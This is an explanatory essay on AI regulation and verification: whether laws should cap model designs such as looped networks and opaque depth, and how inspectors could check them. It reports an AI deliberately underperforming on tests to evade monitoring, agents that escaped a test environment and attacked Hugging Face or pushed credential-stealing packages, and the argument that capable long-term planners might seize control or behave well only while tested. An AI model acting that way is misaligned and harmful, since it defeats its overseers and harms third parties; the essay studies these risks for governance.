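A model can also hide its abilities. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

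A model might also hold back on some kinds of work and not on others. Suppose a model completed 8% of a set of coding tasks when testers presented them as safety research, and 15% when they presented the same tasks as research to make AI more capable. If a law required special safeguards for any model that completed at least 12%, this model would be exempt under the first description and covered under the second, even if the company hadn't cheated.

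A regulator could look for such gaps by requiring companies to compare a model's behavior on matched tasks, much as the West Virginia researchers compared cars' emissions on the road and in the laboratory. Choosing the comparisons is harder for AI, because testers have to guess which of many possible changes in wording or setting will affect the model, whereas the emissions researchers already knew to test on the road.

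### Agents that nobody should build

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that governments should bar developers from building long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability, rather than rely on better tests.

They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. The definition includes agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximize reward over a long period.

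People who control an agent's reward can withhold it. The concern is that, for an agent that is capable enough and plans far enough ahead, the best plan for getting reward may therefore be to take control away from them. A short-term agent has less reason to do this, because seizing control takes time and the benefits would come after the period it plans for.

Testing can't settle whether a very capable agent of this kind is safe. If the agent can tell that it is being tested, it may behave well until it has a better opportunity to misbehave, so a good result is weak evidence of safety. To get stronger evidence, testers could try to fool the agent with a real opportunity, but then the test itself could cause a disaster.

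The proposal is close to a construct ban, because it concerns how developers design an agent and applies even if the agent passes every test. But it also depends on capability, so Cohen and colleagues don't want to ban a chess program that looks 30 moves ahead. They suggest that regulators list dangerous capabilities and estimate the resources, such as computing power, needed to build a long-term planning agent with those capabilities. Developers would have to report when they held such resources and how they were using them.

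Inspectors could sometimes check the planning period in the training code. In reinforcement learning, engineers often multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay, so a reward n steps away counts for γ^n of its full value. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value, and the agent has almost no reason to plan for it. If γ is 0.9999, the same reward counts for about 90%.

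This would not catch everything. Some developers don't discount rewards and only score the agent at the end of each task, so the length of the longest task matters more. The definition also gives no number of hours or days at which a plan becomes long-term. A company could also train a model only on short tasks, then put it in a scaffold that saves its plans in a file and gives it the next step each morning. The whole system might pursue a goal for a year even though the model's training rewarded nothing beyond an hour.

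The argument is strongest for agents that could plausibly defeat their testers. It gives much less reason to ban weaker agents, which testers can study safely, and banning them would deprive companies of valuable uses, such as managing a two-year building project. The argument also depends on behaviour in tests being the main evidence available. If researchers could reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, they would not have to give it a chance to misbehave.

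### A trigger that comes too late

The LessWrong post's main objection was that a ban defined by catastrophe applies too late. Parts of SB 53 have a milder version of this problem. According to LawAI, a developer must report a loss of control, or the theft of a frontier model's weights, only if it leads to death or injury. Another category of reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The last is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

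The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face injured nobody. LawAI thinks SB 53 will often fail to cover incidents like this. The EU's definition of a serious incident has a similar gap, because it was written for finished AI systems and its reference to property seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords or other credentials.

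LawAI's remedy is to list events that a company can observe. A developer would have to report any time a model got around its controls or carried out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone was hurt. A federal draft from June had already dropped the requirement that harm actually occur, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

A law can also act on a threatened catastrophe, but then someone has to prove the threat. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft bill by Anthropic, leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its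 leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

The lawyer would instead make companies liable for reaching a dangerous stage, whatever they intended and whether or not harm followed. European data protection law already works this way, since a company can be fined for poor security alone. The post bases its stages on nuclear agreements. Besides the limits on plutonium and missiles, it cites 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and the ban on nuclear tests of any yield.

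These examples are less uniform than the post suggests. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium quantities to plan their checks, and a country may legally hold more under safeguards. The missile figures come from a voluntary agreement on exports. The treaty that bans all nuclear tests has never entered into force. The examples show that governments can agree on measurable warning signs, but they are not a set of working bans.

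The limits on material concern inputs, the missile figures concern a capability, and the test ban concerns an activity, so none of them bans a construct either. The post's suggestions for AI, offered only as illustrations, are all capabilities. They include replicating without help, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving systematically. A company could build a system with these capabilities with or without persistent memory, latent reasoning or a command line, so a rule based on them would still apply if the design changed.

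But an inspector can weigh plutonium, and its weight is the same whether or not anyone is watching. To find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer, a tester has to get it to try, and the model may behave differently when it is being tested.

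## How an inspector could check a model's design

A limit on design is easier to check than a limit on capability only if an inspector can see the design, and outsiders usually can't. The public learned from a press report that Astra might be a looped transformer. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist then promised to share more details of its architecture later. A regulator would need a legal right to see particular records, which would vary with the feature.

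### What each record can show

An inspector visiting the company that makes the travel assistant's model could ask for the network definition (the program that lists the model's layers and the order they run in), the weights, the training code and logs, the scaffold code, and records of the running system.

| Record | Persistent memory | Self-modification | Latent reasoning | Open-ended tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
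| Network definition | Only memory inside the network | No | Layers and loops | No |
| Weights | No | Whether the weights have changed | Very little | No |
| Training code and logs | No | Online learning | How the model learned to use its intermediate text | Tools used in training |
| Scaffold code | Yes | Permission to edit files | Whether agents exchange internal numbers | Yes |
| Running records | Notes saved and reused | Changes made | Loops run | Commands run |

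A network definition can be short. If the model runs 20 layers four times, it might contain these lines:

```python
for i in range(loops):        # loops = 4
    for layer in layers:      # 20 different layers
        x = layer(x)
```

The inspector can see at once that the network loops, but the number of loops may be set in a file that the company can change after she leaves. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Looped Transformers* that some looped networks can run a different number of loops each time.

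An inspector can learn much less about looping from the weights, because the company stores one copy of the 20 layers however many times the model runs them. The weights also don't show the order in which the layers run. Running two layers as A, B, A, B gives different results from running them as A, A, B, B, even though the weights are the same.

The amount of computation is more informative. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) explains that running a model's layers L times takes about L times the computation but needs no extra stored weights. A model with 50 billion weights does roughly 100 billion arithmetic operations to process a token once. If the running records show 400 billion operations per token, the model probably runs its layers about four times. This check is less useful for mixture-of-experts models, because they leave many of their weights unused for each token.

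An inspector needs the training code to decide whether a model's intermediate text counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues would not count the text if training traced errors back through it as it does through ordinary internal numbers, because this could give the words meanings that people don't know. They also want companies to disclose when a model has learned from the outputs of a much deeper one, because the shallower model might pick up skills it could not have learned alone, such as hiding messages in its reasoning.

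The scaffold code shows how agents communicate, as well as what memory and tools they have. If several agents exchange internal numbers instead of text, their depth depends on the longest chain through the group. Redwood Research warns that agents can also share parts of their internal state with only a small increase in depth, so an inspector should ask about communication separately from depth.

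Records of a system's operation show how it used its features. OpenAI already monitors complete records of Astra's internal work, including its chains of thought, and an inspector could ask for a random sample of them.

### Why testing the model is not enough

A network might have one layer, which doubles a number and adds 1. If the network runs this layer four times, an input of 3 becomes 7, then 15, 31 and 63. Another network could store four copies of the layer and run each copy once. It would give the same output as the looped network for every input.

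The same is true of real models. Running 20 layers four times is the same calculation as running 80 layers in which each group of 20 is a copy of the first. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) states the general rule that a unit of p layers looped L times unrolls into a transformer with pL layers. A tester could put a million questions to both versions and get the same answers, apart from random word choices, so no test of behaviour can show which one the company is running.

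A model's behaviour can still hint at its design. A model that solves long problems without writing anything down may be unusually deep, or it may be an ordinary model with better training.

Looped and unlooped models do differ when engineers train them separately, because the unlooped layers then learn different weights. Le and colleagues describe a comparison between a block of 12 layers run twice and a network with 24 separate layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3 for the unlooped model, but was slightly worse at predicting text. An inspector who saw only one of these scores could not tell which design produced it.

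### A ban on recurrence or a cap on depth?

A ban on "recurrence" would outlaw the looped model but not the version with copied layers, although both run 80 layers between readable tokens. It would also outlaw some harmless models, such as ALBERT, a language model from 2020. ALBERT shares weights between layers but runs a fixed number of them, so it is no deeper than an ordinary model with as many layers.

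"Recurrent" is also hard to define. Some designs make small corrections to the shared weights on each pass, so a law would have to specify how similar two layers must be to count as the same one. Every chatbot is recurrent in the sense that it runs again for each token, so the law would have to exempt loops that pass through text.

A cap on opaque serial depth applies equally to both versions, because under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, any two networks that always produce the same answers have the same depth.

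The small example also shows why the exact depth is hard to find. Four layers that each double a number and add 1 take eight steps, but one layer that multiplies by 16 and adds 15 gives the same answers in two. Real layers contain operations that normally prevent such shortcuts, but nobody can be sure that a large network has no shortcuts. An inspector could still check a developer's calculation of an upper bound, much as a tool checks a decidable rule. Sheffield and colleagues report that AI models already on sale can calculate good bounds if they have the details of the architecture.

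The inspector would still need to know how the company runs the model and which parts of its computation people can read. Both affect the depth of DiffusionGemma, a Google model that revises its text in steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that it is about 1.1 times as deep as a comparable Gemma model if people can read what it passes from one step to the next, and roughly 48 times as deep if they can't. The second figure assumes the model runs for its maximum of 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which cuts that figure to about a third.

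A depth rule needs to pay special attention to looped networks, because engineers may be able to deepen one by changing a single setting, whereas they have to add and train new layers to deepen an ordinary network. A cap should therefore apply to the network's depth at the highest number of loops its settings allow, and the company should have to log the number it uses.

### What inspectors could do, and how soon

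*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates many ways for governments to check each other's AI projects. Many of these methods would also work within one country.

| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with staff | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors reviewing code | Medium | 1–2 years |
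| Rerunning parts of training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Chips that run only approved operations | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Chips that block forbidden operations | Low | 2–15 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year. "Low" means the method is very difficult technically or politically. The times assume governments as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the ratings, so the order of the methods is more useful than the dates.

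The forbidden list is the closest of these to a coding standard's ban. Scher and Thiergart's example is backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight during training. Blocking it would prevent ordinary online learning. But backpropagation is mathematically similar to what a chip does when it runs a model. To block it, a regulator would probably have to replace AI developers' software with approved libraries and stop them from writing code outside these. Scher and Thiergart warn that this "may be impossible". A forbidden list would be even less useful against looping, because a loop only repeats operations that every model needs.

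With an approved list, an authority would certify a complete use, such as running a named model on a named type of server, and issue the code for it. The chips would not run anything else. This could fix the number of loops, but it would also fix every other detail of the use, so engineers would need a new certificate to try even a small change.

Rerunning parts of training is more practical. The company keeps copies of the weights from different points in training, along with the data and settings, and an inspector repeats a few short stretches to see whether she gets the same weights. Suppose the records divide training into 10,000 stretches and the company has falsified 5% of them. If she reruns 50 at random, she repeats 0.5% of the work and has a 92% chance of picking at least one falsified stretch.

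This method can also distinguish the two networks that no question could tell apart. In a looped network, each shared weight gets a single update that adds up the contributions from every pass, as *DeepLoop* (2026) explains. If the company had trained 80 separate layers that began as copies, each would have received its own update and they would soon have differed. Finding a place to do the rerun is hard because the inspector needs the company's most valuable files. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust, which they think would take one to six years to set up.

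### What a chip can prove

Chips might one day do some of this checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Several rely on attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a report about what it is running. In principle, a company could use such reports to prove that it had run a safety test, left out a forbidden dataset or stayed below a limit on computing power, without revealing the model's architecture or weights.

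Current chips can prove much less. Nvidia's H100 can show that it started up with approved firmware, and it can protect a calculation on a single chip. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 this protection did not cover work shared among several AI chips, but frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. The H100 also counts arithmetic operations, which could help an inspector compare a model's computation with its weights. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, so they would be weak evidence if a company wanted to mislead the inspector. They also can't distinguish a looped network from its unrolled copy, because both do the same number of operations.

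A more ambitious proposal puts a second, tamper-proof processor beside the AI chip to record facts about the model and its training. Ansari rates this as needing research and development. On-chip meters for computing power could take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to become widespread enough. Other hardware proposals don't examine the model's design, such as the controls described in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), which could slow a chip by up to 80% if a model misbehaved.

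Physical inspection is the only verification method that Ansari rates as fully ready for use, but it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Ansari argues that tampering with governance hardware must leave evidence but doesn't have to be impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, works on the same principle.

### Secrets, updates and copies

Companies will object that an inspector who reads the network definition learns trade secrets worth billions of dollars. To protect these secrets, inspectors could live on site with limited outside contact, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. The resident evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could read the definition at the company and report only whether the model complies. The public would then have to trust a confidential audit. To reduce this problem, Redwood Research proposes that companies publish their method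 of calculating depth, with redactions, and apply it to open-weight models. Anyone can download those models' weights, so outsiders could at least check the method.

Inspectors would not need to review a model's design after every update. A developer might change the weights every week and the architecture once a year, so most updates would need only a new hash and a statement that the network definition is the same. Between visits, inspectors could watch for unexplained changes in the chips' power use and network traffic. In Scher and Thiergart's version, inspectors first measure these patterns during approved work, while they have access to the code, and ask to see the code again if the patterns change. It is unclear how stable the patterns would be. Inspectors may also struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code the company runs.

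Unreleased models are harder to check, because an inspector can't ask for the design of a model she has never heard of. She could start by checking how the company used its chips. A company with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If it can account for only 2.7 million, she can ask what the other 300,000 were used for.

Employees may be the best source on hidden models, because a company can more easily leave a project out of its records than hide it from the engineers who build it. An employee probably knows whether a model loops, even if she doesn't know its exact depth. Employees need protection before they speak, and Scher and Thiergart propose interviews in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety, and reporting channels that can withstand surveillance. For international agreements, they also propose offering asylum.

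These checks don't cover open-weight models after their release. Because the design is public, anyone can calculate its depth, but they can also change it. Le and colleagues describe methods that turn an ordinary trained model into a looped one with further training, in one case on 15 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs. Inspectors who visited the original developer would learn nothing about such a copy. Whoever altered the model would have to take on the duty to report its depth, and inspectors could realistically check only those who run it at scale.
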